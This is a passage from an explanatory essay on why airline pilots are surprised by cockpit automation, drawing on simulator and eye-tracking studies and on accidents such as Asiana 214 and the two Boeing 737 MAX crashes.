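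Javaux developed this theory to explain results that were already known, so its agreement with them is weak support. The estimates of how often pilots meet each condition came from instructors rather than flight records. Javaux also predicted some difficulties that nobody had reported, and instructors at the Belgian airline Sabena then confirmed them. These confirmed predictions are better evidence, though Javaux does not say how many predictions failed and calls the results preliminary.

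A simplified mental model need not be dangerous. *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design* (Crow, Javaux and Rushby, 2000) describes an attempt to find the simplest model with which a pilot could still fly the Airbus A340 safely. Seven Airbus instructors and test pilots rated how important it is for a pilot to know each condition for a mode change. For example, they thought a pilot must know that both autopilots can be engaged only when approach mode is armed or active, but could safely forget the limits on how far the nose may point up or down. They agreed on some mode changes and differed widely on others, so even experts may not know which gaps are safe.

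### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three passengers died. A captain in training on the 777 was flying. An experienced 777 captain was supervising the trainee on his first flight as an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

The NTSB (2014), in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, traced how the autothrottle stopped controlling airspeed. The aircraft was too high on its approach in clear weather. To descend faster, the trainee selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. That altitude was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The trainee then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. None of the three pilots noticed that this put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does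 not control airspeed.

As at Schiphol, idle thrust looked right at first. At 500 feet, the aircraft reached its approach speed of 137 knots and kept slowing. The crew noticed the low speed at about 200 feet. According to the NTSB, the instructor called "speed" at 90 feet, with the aircraft at 110 knots, and added thrust. By then the aircraft was too low and slow to climb away.

The NTSB concluded that the trainee's "faulty mental model" led to the accidental loss of automatic speed control. The trainee misunderstood how the autopilot and autothrottle share control of speed in flight level change mode, and what happens when a pilot overrides the thrust levers in that mode. The trainee also misunderstood a safety feature that activates the autothrottle if the speed falls too low. As Bramble explained, this feature does not work in HOLD.

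Jacobsen reports in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* that the trainee told investigators the autothrottle was "always working". Javaux's account predicts this sort of belief, in which someone remembers a general rule but forgets its exception, though nobody can tell whether the trainee had ever learned the exception. Cox, an NTSB investigator on the case, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that all three pilots, not just the trainee, said shortly after the crash that they thought the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and held the approach speed. People may misremember what they believed before a crash, but the investigators also found gaps in other Asiana pilots' understanding of the autothrottle.

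The crew nearly restored speed control without knowing it. Asiana pilots had an informal habit of turning both flight directors off on a visual approach and then turning on the supervising pilot's again. If both had been off at the same moment, the autothrottle would have left HOLD and kept the aircraft at 137 knots, but on this flight one was always on. The NTSB found no mention of the habit in Boeing's 777 manuals.

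Asiana accepted that its pilots were at fault for the loss of speed, but it also blamed the aircraft. According to AIN (2014), the airline argued that the autothrottle's logic was inconsistent and that pilots were not adequately warned when it stopped maintaining speed. The NTSB placed more of the responsibility on the crew. It found that the probable cause included their handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to go around. The contributing factors included fatigue, poor communication between the pilots and the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

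The gap in knowledge explains only part of the accident. Understanding HOLD would have given a pilot good reason to watch the airspeed, but even one who had never heard of it could have seen from the airspeed display that the aircraft was getting too slow.

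## Why do people miss what the machine is showing them?

The displays in front of the Asiana pilots showed the falling airspeed and the word HOLD, but that did not make this information observable. For Woods and Sarter, observability depends on the person and the moment as well as on the display. A pilot waiting for a particular reading can take it in at a glance, while one talking to air traffic control may not notice it.

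Woods and Sarter propose a demanding test of observability: whether a display helps people notice things they were not looking for. The moving map in a modern cockpit does well on this test because it shows where the aircraft is going as well as where it is, and an odd-looking route stands out without any calculation. A pilot who checks the map for the next turn may also see that the route beyond it goes the wrong way.

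### Three letters on a display

Pilots can miss what a mode annunciation means even when it is correct and in plain view. The Boeing 747-400 can cruise level in either of two vertical navigation modes, VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT. At the planned descent point, it will start down by itself in VNAV PTH but stay level in VNAV ALT. Until then, the pilot can't tell the modes apart from the aircraft's motion. A green box surrounds a new mode for ten seconds, and after that only the last three letters distinguish one mode from the other. The pilot has to read those letters, recall what they mean and apply them to a descent that may be a long way off.

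One pilot told Woods and Sarter that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it", but nobody can do that for a whole flight. Zon, Neary and colleagues (2003), in *Visual INTeraction and Human Effectiveness in the Cockpit, II*, report that electronic displays have disrupted the traditional way of scanning the instruments. Crews now have to ask themselves specific questions to know what to look for, and those questions come from their mental model of the automation. A pilot who does not know that one form of vertical navigation will never start the descent has no reason to check which form is active.

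### Is the trouble automation or missing feedback?

The psychologist Donald Norman (1989) argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that people were blaming automation for a fault in its design, inadequate feedback. He discussed three main cases, one of which involved no automation.

In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod, and the captain died. The first officer had remarked that they were too low, but the captain, who was incapacitated and possibly already dead from a heart attack, had not answered. His silence seemed normal because he was the president of the airline, had just hired the first officer, often flew low and hardly ever acknowledged calls. In an earlier United Airlines test, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during simulated approaches. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilots took between 30 seconds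 and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

A crew reported another case to NASA in 1987. Shortly after their three-engine airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed fuel dropping in a tank that was not supposed to be feeding the engines. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. A large fuel leak had put the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been turning the wheel to keep the wings level.

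That wheel was in front of the pilots the whole time. While writing the paper, Norman took part in an informal re-run of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer in the re-run had read the report, but he missed the wheel's position too. This was a single trial, but it illustrates how a cue can be available yet barely observable.

Norman then imagines two captains, one who hands control to the autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. For both captains, the flying is now automatic. But if a fuel leak develops, the first officer will probably remark that the aircraft needs more and more correction, while the autopilot will just correct it. Since both captains have given up the controls, Norman concludes that the difference is the first officer's running commentary.

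This is persuasive, though the Cape Cod crash also shows that a human partner may fail to provide the commentary, and Norman had not yet tested the comparison in an experiment. He also still faults automation as people actually built it. When a machine replaces a talkative colleague, the crew loses the commentary unless a designer replaces it. Norman suggests that designers often don't, partly because the machine works without it. Their task seems complete once the autopilot holds the aircraft steady, and telling the crew how hard the autopilot is working doesn't improve its performance.

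As a remedy, Norman proposed making automation either less or more capable. The automation of the time could take over routine work, but it could not handle every abnormality or determine which ones were worth reporting. A programmer could easily write a warning for unusual wheel movement, but in 1989 nobody knew how to build a system that would give sensible feedback on a problem its designers had not foreseen.

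### How an autopilot can hide a growing problem

An autopilot repeatedly compares the aircraft's actual state with the desired one and corrects the difference. If it does this well, the difference stays close to zero even as an underlying problem gets worse. The trouble then shows in the size of the correction, which a crew cannot see by watching the flight path.

A simple model shows why the trouble can then appear so suddenly. Suppose that a disturbance *d* grows steadily, and that the autopilot can cancel it up to a limit *L*. The effect on the flight path is

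0 while *d* ≤ *L*, and *d* − *L* once *d* > *L*.

If *d* grows by one unit a minute and *L* is 10 units, the aircraft flies normally for ten minutes. A crew who could see the autopilot's effort would have a clue within the first few minutes, but a crew who see only the flight path learn of the problem when the autopilot has no capacity left. If they disconnect it at that point, they lose its whole correction at once and have to supply their own immediately. The roll in the fuel-leak case was a mild version of this, because the crew found the problem before the autopilot reached its limit.

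In February 1985, a China Airlines 747 was some 300 nautical miles northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine slowly lost power. The uneven thrust would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it no longer could. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

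Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control and note that ice on the wings can also lead to it. A more capable autopilot may not solve the problem. Raising *L* in the model lets the aircraft cope with larger disturbances, but the crew also see nothing wrong for longer and must take over a larger correction.

### What twenty 747 pilots looked at

Pilots may miss a mode change because they don't look at the annunciation, look without taking it in, or read it without knowing what it implies. In a simulator study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded where pilots looked and what they did, and tested the pilots' mental models. Together, these measures could help to tell the three explanations apart.

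In *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400, made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator without motion. They used real airline checklists and procedures, and an experimenter acted as the other pilot. The events included a change of runway that deleted the take-off speeds, new altitude limits, a turn off the planned route and, as in the earlier 737 study, the loss of the glide slope signal. An eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. After the flight, the pilots answered questions about how the automation behaves.

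Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, give many of the figures. During an automated approach, pilots spent 14 per cent of their time looking at the aircraft's attitude (whether it is pitched or banked), 9 per cent at airspeed and 7 per cent at altitude. They spent 2 per cent on the mode annunciations. That is not neglect in itself, because airspeed changes constantly and a mode may stay the same for a long time. What matters more is whether they looked when the mode changed:

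| How the mode changed | Changes with no look at the annunciation within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| The pilot selected the new mode | 34% |
| The system changed it, as the pilot could expect from the aircraft's behaviour | 31% |
| The system changed it, and the pilot had less reason to expect it | 40% |

Pilots checked the display no more reliably after changes they had commanded than after automatic changes they expected. One possible reason is that the annunciations are some distance from the panel where pilots select modes, which Mumaw listed among Boeing's concerns before the team had analysed the data. Having a reason to expect a change may matter more than having commanded it, but the differences are small, and Mumaw and colleagues do not report whether they are larger than chance would produce.

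The rates are also close to what random glancing would produce. If each glance at the annunciations lasts 0.4 seconds and glances take up 2 per cent of a pilot's time, the pilot looks once every 20 seconds on average. If the glances come at random moments, the chance that none falls within a given 20-second period is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. This result depends on the assumed length of a glance (0.3 seconds gives 26 per cent), and the 2 per cent figure comes from take-offs and approaches only. Even so, the similarity raises the possibility that the green box around a new mode attracts few extra looks.

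### Looking without noticing, and noticing without understanding

Many of the pilots who did look still failed to act. Three times in each flight, the experimenters replaced the correct mode annunciation with one that was wrong for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. Eleven pilots looked at the first false mode, ten at the second and ten at the third. A pilot called the mode out as wrong in only one of these 31 cases.

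Mumaw and colleagues offer two explanations: the pilots may have looked at the text without noticing it, or read it without knowing enough about the modes to see that it was wrong. Some pilots may also have noticed the odd text but decided it didn't matter because the aircraft was flying normally.

That last explanation does not fit another test, in which the mode had real consequences. During the cruise, the aircraft went into VNAV ALT, so it would not descend at the planned point. Only four of the twenty pilots made sure they were in VNAV PTH in time. Nine others looked at the words VNAV ALT but did not change the mode. The remaining seven either did not look or had gaps in their eye-tracking data.

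Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why. This automation surprise occurred under controlled conditions, with a correct annunciation on the display. A more conspicuous annunciation might have helped some of the seven pilots who had not looked at it, but nine had. Brighter text would not have helped any of those nine who read the letters but did not know what they implied.

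The eye data cannot show how many of the nine were in that position. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens concluded that low observability and gaps in the pilots' understanding both contributed. The two are hard to separate here because how much readers learn from an abbreviation depends on how well they know what it stands for.

### Calling out modes without looking

The 747 study could not show whether a second pilot would catch what the first one missed, because an experimenter sat in the other seat. Björklund and colleagues (2006) tested six real two-pilot crews, each of which flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, with the pilots swapping roles in between. Company policy required the pilots to notice each mode change, verify it on the display and call it out, so that both knew about it.

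According to Mumaw and colleagues, the twelve flights produced 521 mode changes, or about 43 per flight. The crews called out 146 of them (28 per cent). The pilot looked at the annunciation before speaking in only 32 of those cases and made the call first in the other 114. Crews mentioned another 44 changes less formally, seven of them after looking. Of the 418 changes with usable eye data, there were 40 per cent in which the pilot did not look at the annunciation within 20 seconds.

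These crews apparently relied little on the annunciations and kept track of the automation mainly in other ways. A pilot who has just pressed a button can announce the mode without checking, and will usually be right. The call still tells the other pilot something useful, but it is based on what the first pilot expects, so it cannot catch a case like Bangalore, where the system had entered a mode nobody intended. Woods and Sarter had already warned that telling pilots to watch the annunciations closely or call out changes is generally ineffective.

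These two studies agree well on how often pilots fail to look, but they cover only twenty pilots and six crews, all in Boeing simulators. Mumaw and colleagues reviewed research on airline pilots' eye movements in 2020 and found no other studies that linked fixations to particular events in this way. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, still describes the data on how pilots monitor as limited.

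### What an eye tracker cannot show

If the 747 study had used only eye tracking, the 31 looks at false modes would have counted as successes. Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why looking at a display does not prove that a pilot is aware of what it shows. Pilots' minds wander during long periods of monitoring, and their eyes may stay on a display while they think about a holiday. They may also look at one thing while listening to a complicated clearance on the radio.

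People can miss something even when they are concentrating on the right place. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, viewers followed one part of the action in a video, and almost half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Mumaw and Billman think something similar can happen when a pilot checks a setting and expects it to be right. They cite Spanair flight 5022, whose crew checked the flaps before take-off without seeing that the setting was wrong.

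On the other hand, the 20-second figures may overstate how many changes pilots were unaware of, because pilots can pick up information through peripheral vision. Peripheral vision works best for movement, such as a rapidly changing airspeed scale or the sudden appearance of a box. It is much less likely to help a pilot tell VNAV ALT from VNAV PTH.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with evidence of what pilots do, say and know. They suggest that the right control action may be the best single measure, since a pilot who takes it has probably noticed and understood the problem. When a pilot does nothing, evaluators need other evidence to find where the process broke down. For example, they can hide the display for a moment and ask for the current value, or ask afterwards how the mode behaves. Questions during the flight may prompt pilots to monitor more carefully than usual,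 while answers given afterwards depend on memory.

### What the crew needs to know

A display can report the active mode accurately and still omit most of what a crew needs in order to predict the aircraft's behaviour. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, lists what an interface should convey about the automation, including when it is working exactly as its designers intended. The table sets each item on Mumaw's list beside an illustrative case:

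| What the interface should convey | A case in which the crew lacked it or missed it |
|---|---|
| The automation's state | The 747 pilots looked at VNAV ALT and did not change it |
| Its current targets | The 737 crew did not notice an old cruise altitude in the computer |
| Limits on its ability to reach those targets | In a 737 climb, the engines cannot sustain the selected rate |
| Whether it is approaching an operating boundary | The China Airlines autopilot was running out of correction |
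| Whether its data are valid | The Schiphol autothrottle accepted a height of −8 feet |
| Whether its behaviour is reasonable in the situation | The same autothrottle cut the thrust in mid-approach |
| How to intervene | It then pulled back the levers that the first officer had pushed forward |

The cockpits in these cases showed the automation's state and targets as abbreviations and numbers, though not always where the crew would look. Pilots had to work out much of the rest. At Schiphol, for example, the words "retard flare" named the mode correctly but did not show that the mode made no sense at that height.

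### Why more alarms can make feedback worse

An alarm could be added for each of these gaps, but it is hard to choose when it should sound. In the earlier model, an alarm set at nine units of correction would leave the crew one minute before the autopilot reached its limit. An alarm set at two units would leave eight minutes, but ordinary turbulence might set it off. Woods and Sarter say that simple threshold alarms often sound too early or too late for this reason. They favour feedback that builds up in stages as the automation nears its limit, though what counts as extreme varies with the situation.

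False alarms also add up. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and its alarm always detects it but also sounds falsely on one flight in 1,000. In 10,000 flights, the crew will hear about eleven alarms, only one of them genuine. Each such alarm may seem worth having on its own, but a crew with thirty of them in the cockpit will hear a false one about every 33 flights and will have good reason to doubt the next.

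Even a true alarm can do harm if it goes off at a bad time. Woods and Sarter point out that crews have to monitor, communicate and process information more as a situation gets worse, so anything that takes effort to interpret burdens them most when they have the least attention to spare. Their example is a constant warning about trim (an adjustment that holds the aircraft steady) during a difficult situation, when the crew may mainly want to silence it. Even a loud alert may not get the crew's attention. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents in which apparently disoriented pilots kept pushing the nose down while a voice alert repeated "terrain, terrain", sometimes for as long as ten seconds.

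Designers who add indications one at a time, after each incident, make more data available but may reduce observability. Woods and Sarter want designers to develop related signals together and test them with crews, adjusting how noticeable each one is and when it appears. Norman similarly wanted feedback to resemble the talk of a good crew, which is continual but rarely intrusive. A second officer who notices an odd fuel reading can see that the captain is busy and wait a few seconds before mentioning it, whereas a simple alarm goes off whenever the reading crosses a threshold.

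## What happens when the three conditions meet?

Each of the three conditions can make the others worse. Vertical navigation, the part of the Boeing 737-300's flight management system that calculates climbs and descents, drew more complaints than any other feature in Sarter and Woods's pilot survey. In 25 reports, pilots said they could not picture the computer's calculated path, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. A moving map showed them the route over the ground, but no comparable display showed the descent. Pilots who cannot see the planned descent have little chance to learn how the computer plans one. As a result, they do not know when to check on it, and the computer can start or change the descent without a new command.

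### How weak feedback, wrong models and uninstructed actions interact

Weak feedback keeps a faulty mental model in place. In a 1993 NASA report, Sarter and Woods discuss the results of their simulator study and write that a lack of feedback about the automation can limit pilots' ability to learn from experience and correct their mental models. The lack of feedback also limits how well pilots learn to read the indications they do have.

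Suppose a pilot believes that vertical-speed mode will hold any selected climb rate, but the pilot selects one that is too steep and the system switches to level change mode. The pilot can learn about this exception by noticing the new annunciation, but a pilot who notices only the slower climb may attribute it to warm air or a heavy load, and will still hold the wrong belief on the next flight.

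Weak feedback also makes a faulty mental model more harmful. When the displays do not show what the automation will do next, pilots have to work it out from memory and their mental models. They therefore rely most on the parts of their models that they have had the least chance to correct.

Sarter and Woods offer this link as an interpretation of their results. Each pilot flew the simulated trip only once, so the study could not show a mental model failing to improve over time. But the link fits Hutchins's later finding that pilots still did not fully understand the A320's managed descent after eighteen months of flying the plane.

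Users with a wrong mental model then direct their attention to the wrong place. According to Sarter and Woods, pilots who fail to anticipate a mode change cannot divide their attention well, so they miss problems they could have caught before the aircraft behaved oddly. This probably happened in the Bangalore crash.

The effect of a machine acting on its own is less certain. Pressing a button cues the user to look, and that cue is missing when the machine acts without instruction. But the 747-400 study offers weak evidence that this does most harm when the user's mental model does not predict the change.

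Automation that acts on its own may also be harder to learn. A pilot who presses a button and sees the result can connect the two, but the cause is less obvious when an old entry or a sensor reading triggers the action. Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, notes that a wrong navigation entry made before the aircraft leaves the gate may not affect the flight until many hours later. By then, the pilot may have forgotten making it.

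Olson also describes a cycle, taken from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, that shows how these effects can build up. A person who supervises automation plans what it should do, gives it instructions, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Pilots use what they learn on one flight to plan the next. If weak feedback hides a problem during monitoring, the pilot doesn't learn from it and may make the same plan again.

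### Why it matters that the conditions occur together

Because of these links, weak displays and gaps in users' knowledge may often affect the same mode changes. To see why this matters, suppose a fleet of aircraft makes 1,000 indirect mode changes. The displays show 200 of them poorly, and users fail to predict 100. Since all 1,000 happen without an immediately preceding command, any change that is both poorly displayed and unpredicted meets all three conditions.

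If the two problems are independent, users fail to predict 10 per cent of the poorly displayed changes, the same as for any others. That makes 20 changes with both problems. Now suppose that users have learned less about the poorly displayed changes and fail to predict 40 per cent of them. In that case, 80 changes have both problems:

| Type of change | Problems independent | Problems linked |
|---|---|---|
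| Poorly displayed and unpredicted | 20 | 80 |
| Poorly displayed but predicted | 180 | 120 |
| Well displayed but unpredicted | 80 | 20 |
| Well displayed and predicted | 720 | 780 |

Both columns contain 200 poorly displayed changes and 100 unpredicted ones. An airline that assessed its displays in one study and its pilots' knowledge in another would get these totals in either case, and would not discover that four times as many changes had both problems in one case as in the other.

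More overlap can raise or lower the number of surprises. If either a good display or a correct prediction is enough to prevent a surprise, only the changes in the top row cause one, and the number rises from 20 to 80. If either problem is enough to cause a surprise, the number falls from 280 to 220 because the problems are concentrated in fewer changes.

More generally, the link changes the expected number of surprises by

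60 × (*p*<sub>both</sub> + *p*<sub>neither</sub> − *p*<sub>display</sub> − *p*<sub>prediction</sub>),

where each *p* is the chance that a mode change causes a surprise when it has both problems, neither problem, only a poor display or only a failed prediction. Suppose that the chance is 1 per cent with neither problem, 5 per cent with either one alone and 9 per cent with both. The effects then simply add up, and the link makes no difference to the total. If the chance with both problems is 50 per cent instead, the expected number of surprises rises from about 30 to about 55.

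In both of these cases, surprises would be most likely when all three conditions meet. The link increases the total only if a poor display and a failed prediction do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. This is plausible, since a clear display can alert a pilot who did not expect a change, and a pilot who expects one may search for even a faint sign of it. But a good display may do little to protect a pilot who lacks the right knowledge. In the 747-400 study, nine pilots looked at the correct annunciation before the planned descent and still did not change the mode.

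### What changed on the Airbus A320

Sarter and Woods next studied the Airbus A320, one of the most highly automated airliners of its time. They expected its newer design to change the kinds of problem pilots had. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Woods and Sarter, 1997) examined pilots' operational experience of the aircraft, including automation surprises. A follow-up with the same main title (Sarter and Woods, 2000) used a full-mission simulation, in which pilots fly a complete trip under realistic conditions. Researchers can then watch a problem develop as well as ask pilots what they remember of it.

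The simulation showed that mode errors and automation surprises still occurred on the A320. Olson describes a fatal mode error from January 1992, when an A320 crew approaching Strasbourg tried to set a descent angle of about 3 degrees. In the active mode, their entry instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, an aircraft on a 3-degree descent loses about 750 feet per minute. The aircraft therefore descended more than four times as fast as the crew intended and crashed several miles short of the runway.

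Sarter and Woods also found that there appeared to be more situations in which pilots might intervene late, or not at all, when the automation did something undesirable. They suggest that the aircraft's greater autonomy and coupling may be the reason.

Autonomy could have this effect because it makes errors of omission possible. Olson reports a similar shift in cockpit automation generally, with pilots taking fewer incorrect control actions but more often failing to act when they should.

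Coupling between subsystems could delay the response further. The pilot may notice a problem in one subsystem when the cause is in another. If the pilot corrects only the first, the second may recreate the problem, as the autothrottle did at Schiphol.

This explanation is reasonable but hard to separate from other features of the A320, including a change in feedback. On other airliners, the thrust levers move when the automation changes the thrust, so pilots can see and feel the change, but on the A320 they stay still. The *British Airways Airbus A320 Pilots' Autothrust Survey* (1991) asked the airline's pilots about this design, which was controversial at the time. It concluded that the A320's system was better for engaging automatic thrust and selecting standard power settings, while moving levers were better for disengaging it and for providing information. Weaker feedback might therefore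 have contributed to the late interventions, along with autonomy and coupling. However, moving levers are not a sure remedy, since the 737 at Schiphol had them.

### Why some surprises are harder to recover from

Most surprises do no serious harm. Woods and Sarter found that coordination between crews and automation occasionally broke down in everyday flying, usually without significant consequences. They use "going sour" for the rare cases in which a minor problem becomes an accident through a series of misunderstandings, wrong actions and missed chances to act. Crews usually have the skill to stop such a sequence, but they are more likely to fail when several other things are wrong, such as fatigue, poor teamwork, an unfamiliar situation or a late handover from the automation.

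The design of the automation also affects the crew's chance of recovery. In Woods and Sarter's studies, pilots described automation that was "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct when time is short". "Strong" refers to the automation's authority, and "silent" refers to its weak feedback. "Difficult to direct" means that users cannot easily change what the system is doing without taking over the whole task by hand.

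Authority and directability matter most after the user has discovered the problem. Suppose automated systems on two aircraft start an unwanted descent, and both crews notice it at the same moment. A crew that can stop the descent with a light pull on the controls may face only a nuisance, but a crew that has to find and switch off a system that can overpower them may run out of height first.

The crash of an Airbus A300-600 at Nagoya in April 1994 shows how this can happen. According to Olson, the first officer accidentally activated go-around mode during the approach. The autopilot began to raise the nose by adjusting the trim, while the pilots pushed forward on the controls to continue the landing. They did not realise that the autopilot's trim was making the aircraft hard to control. As then designed, the autopilot did not disengage when pilots pushed against it. The nose rose almost to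 vertical, the aircraft stalled, and 264 people died.

A system's authority can also contribute to a surprise. A protection system can overrule a pilot's input only because its designers gave it that power, and the pilot may not expect it to. But a pilot may be just as surprised by a weak system as by a powerful one, and have much more trouble recovering from the powerful one.

A common remedy for poor directability is to let the user switch the automation off. Woods and Sarter object that this leaves only two choices, fully automatic or fully manual. A user who takes over must then do the whole job, often while the situation is getting worse. Woods and Sarter want users to be able to correct part of what the automation is doing and leave the rest to it.

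Pilots may also wait too long to switch off the automation. Woods and Sarter heard of crews who, when the automation did not do what it was supposed to do, kept trying to make it follow its programme instead of changing to a simpler mode. A pilot who thinks the last instruction was wrong will naturally try to correct it, but this takes time and may fail if the pilot has misunderstood the mode.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

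Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In each case, a faulty sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like the previous version of the 737. The system moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that trims the aircraft, when the nose appeared too high. It relied on a single sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally.

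In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues draw on the Indonesian investigation to reconstruct the Lion Air flight from the pilots' point of view. Before MCAS activated, as the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker started to warn of a stall and kept shaking. Within seconds, alerts showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Another alert concerned the pressure that gives the controls their feel. The crew could tell from these alerts that the two sides of the aircraft disagreed, but had to work out for themselves which side was wrong.

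The captain called for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which was a sensible response to the alerts. But the checklist directed attention to the airspeed displays, and the crew apparently never completed it. They then raised the flaps (panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing), as they would after a normal take-off. This armed MCAS, which they did not know existed.

When MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain had the flaps lowered again and retrimmed the aircraft. MCAS could not activate with the flaps down, so according to Barshi and colleagues, the flight could have landed safely if the crew had left them down. The crew raised them again, and it is not clear why from the recording of their conversation. MCAS activated 21 times in succession, and each time the captain used a thumb switch to trim the nose back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not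 trim enough to counter the next activations. The aircraft dived into the sea.

After the first accident, the Ethiopian crew had reportedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it. They switched off the electric trim, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. They could then trim only by turning a wheel in the cockpit, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

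The two accidents differ most in what the crews knew:

| | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Action without an instruction | MCAS moved the stabiliser after the crew raised the flaps | MCAS moved the stabiliser on a false sensor reading |
| Gap in the mental model | The crew did not know about MCAS | The crew had reportedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it |
| Weak feedback | Several alerts, but none that identified MCAS as the cause | No indication that identified MCAS as the cause |
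| Authority | MCAS activated again after each correction | MCAS activated again when the crew restored electric trim |
| Poor directability | The thumb switch countered MCAS but did not disable it | Disabling MCAS left only a wheel that was too hard to turn |

The Lion Air flight met all three conditions for an automation surprise. Its pilots also had a more basic gap in their knowledge than the pilots in the 737-300 studies, because they had never heard of the system, which Boeing had left out of the manual.

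The feedback was weak even though the cockpit was full of warnings. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on about 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. The crew could have seen the trim wheel turning, since cables connect it to the stabiliser. But the autopilot and speed trim, another automatic system, also move the stabiliser, so the wheel's movement would not have identified MCAS as the cause.

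Even a pilot who knew the older 737 well could have been misled. If the autopilot or speed trim pushes the nose down by mistake, pulling back on the control column operates a switch that stops the trim motor. Boeing disabled that switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back. A pilot who did not know which system was pushing the nose down therefore could not predict whether pulling back would stop the trim. Barshi and colleagues also use a formal model to show this inconsistency.

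The Ethiopian accident suggests that filling a gap in knowledge may not be enough. Knowing about MCAS gave that crew a better chance of finding the cause, but the remedy left them with a trim wheel they could not turn. The accident shows that directability can limit what a crew can do with the right knowledge. It does not prove that the knowledge was useless, because it is a single case and knowing a procedure is different from being able to apply it in time.

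The Lion Air flight supports the same distinction between surprise and recovery. The captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 activations of MCAS, a system neither pilot knew about. Barshi and colleagues think the captain may not even have been fully aware of making the corrections. The crew could therefore survive the surprise as long as one of them kept using the correct switch, but MCAS had so much authority that they had to keep using it.

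Both crews had a way out. The Lion Air crew could have left the flaps down, and the thumb switch worked whenever the captain used it. But they did not know that the flaps controlled whether MCAS could activate, and the false stall warning continued throughout. Woods and Sarter warn that such escapes are easy to see in hindsight, when reviewers know which facts mattered. Having a way out is relevant to why the aircraft crashed, but it is weak evidence of how easily the crew could have found it.

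### Why coordination gets harder as time runs out

When a flight goes to plan, the crew and the automation need little coordination. The crew have already entered the route, and both pilots know what should happen next. When the plan breaks down, the crew have to find out what the automation is doing, decide what it should do instead, enter the new instructions and keep each other informed, all while dealing with the original problem. These demands can also grow when events speed up. Woods and Sarter call this growth in demands the escalation principle.

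Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that help mainly during quiet periods and create extra work during busy ones. The flight management system, for example, can save a lot of work in cruise, but a late change of clearance during descent may require the crew to reprogramme it while they fly, talk to air traffic control and prepare to land.

Sarter and Woods found that pilots often had difficulty when they moved between levels of automation, such as from the programmed route to a heading set on the panel and back again. These changes are smaller than the switch from automatic to manual flight, which people often think of as the risky moment, but pilots still have to keep track of which targets are active after each one. They make most of these changes during climb and descent, when they are already busy.

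A small difference in how long the automation takes to use can determine whether the crew keep up. Suppose a pilot in cruise spends 20 seconds of every minute on flying and communication, and checks or adjusts the automation twice a minute for five seconds each time. This work takes 30 seconds, half of each minute. In an emergency, flying and communication might take 40 seconds, and the pilot might need to deal with the automation six times, again for five seconds each. That is 70 seconds of work per minute, so after three minutes the pilot is 30 seconds behind.

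If each interaction took three seconds instead of five, the total would be 58 seconds, and the pilot could barely keep up. The same improvement would hardly matter in cruise, so a test on an uneventful flight could miss a difference that becomes critical in an emergency. Real pilots can drop or share tasks, so they do not fall behind as predictably as this calculation suggests, but they may drop a check that would have revealed the problem.

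Fear can reduce the crew's capacity just as their work increases. Barshi and colleagues think this happened on the Lion Air flight. The first officer did not respond when the captain called for the first steps of the airspeed procedure from memory, and later had trouble finding the checklist. When first asked to take control, the first officer asked the captain to wait and suggested raising the flaps further. Barshi and colleagues interpret these as signs of stress and narrowed attention, but they are inferring this from a recording and cannot rule out other explanations, such as poor knowledge of the procedure.

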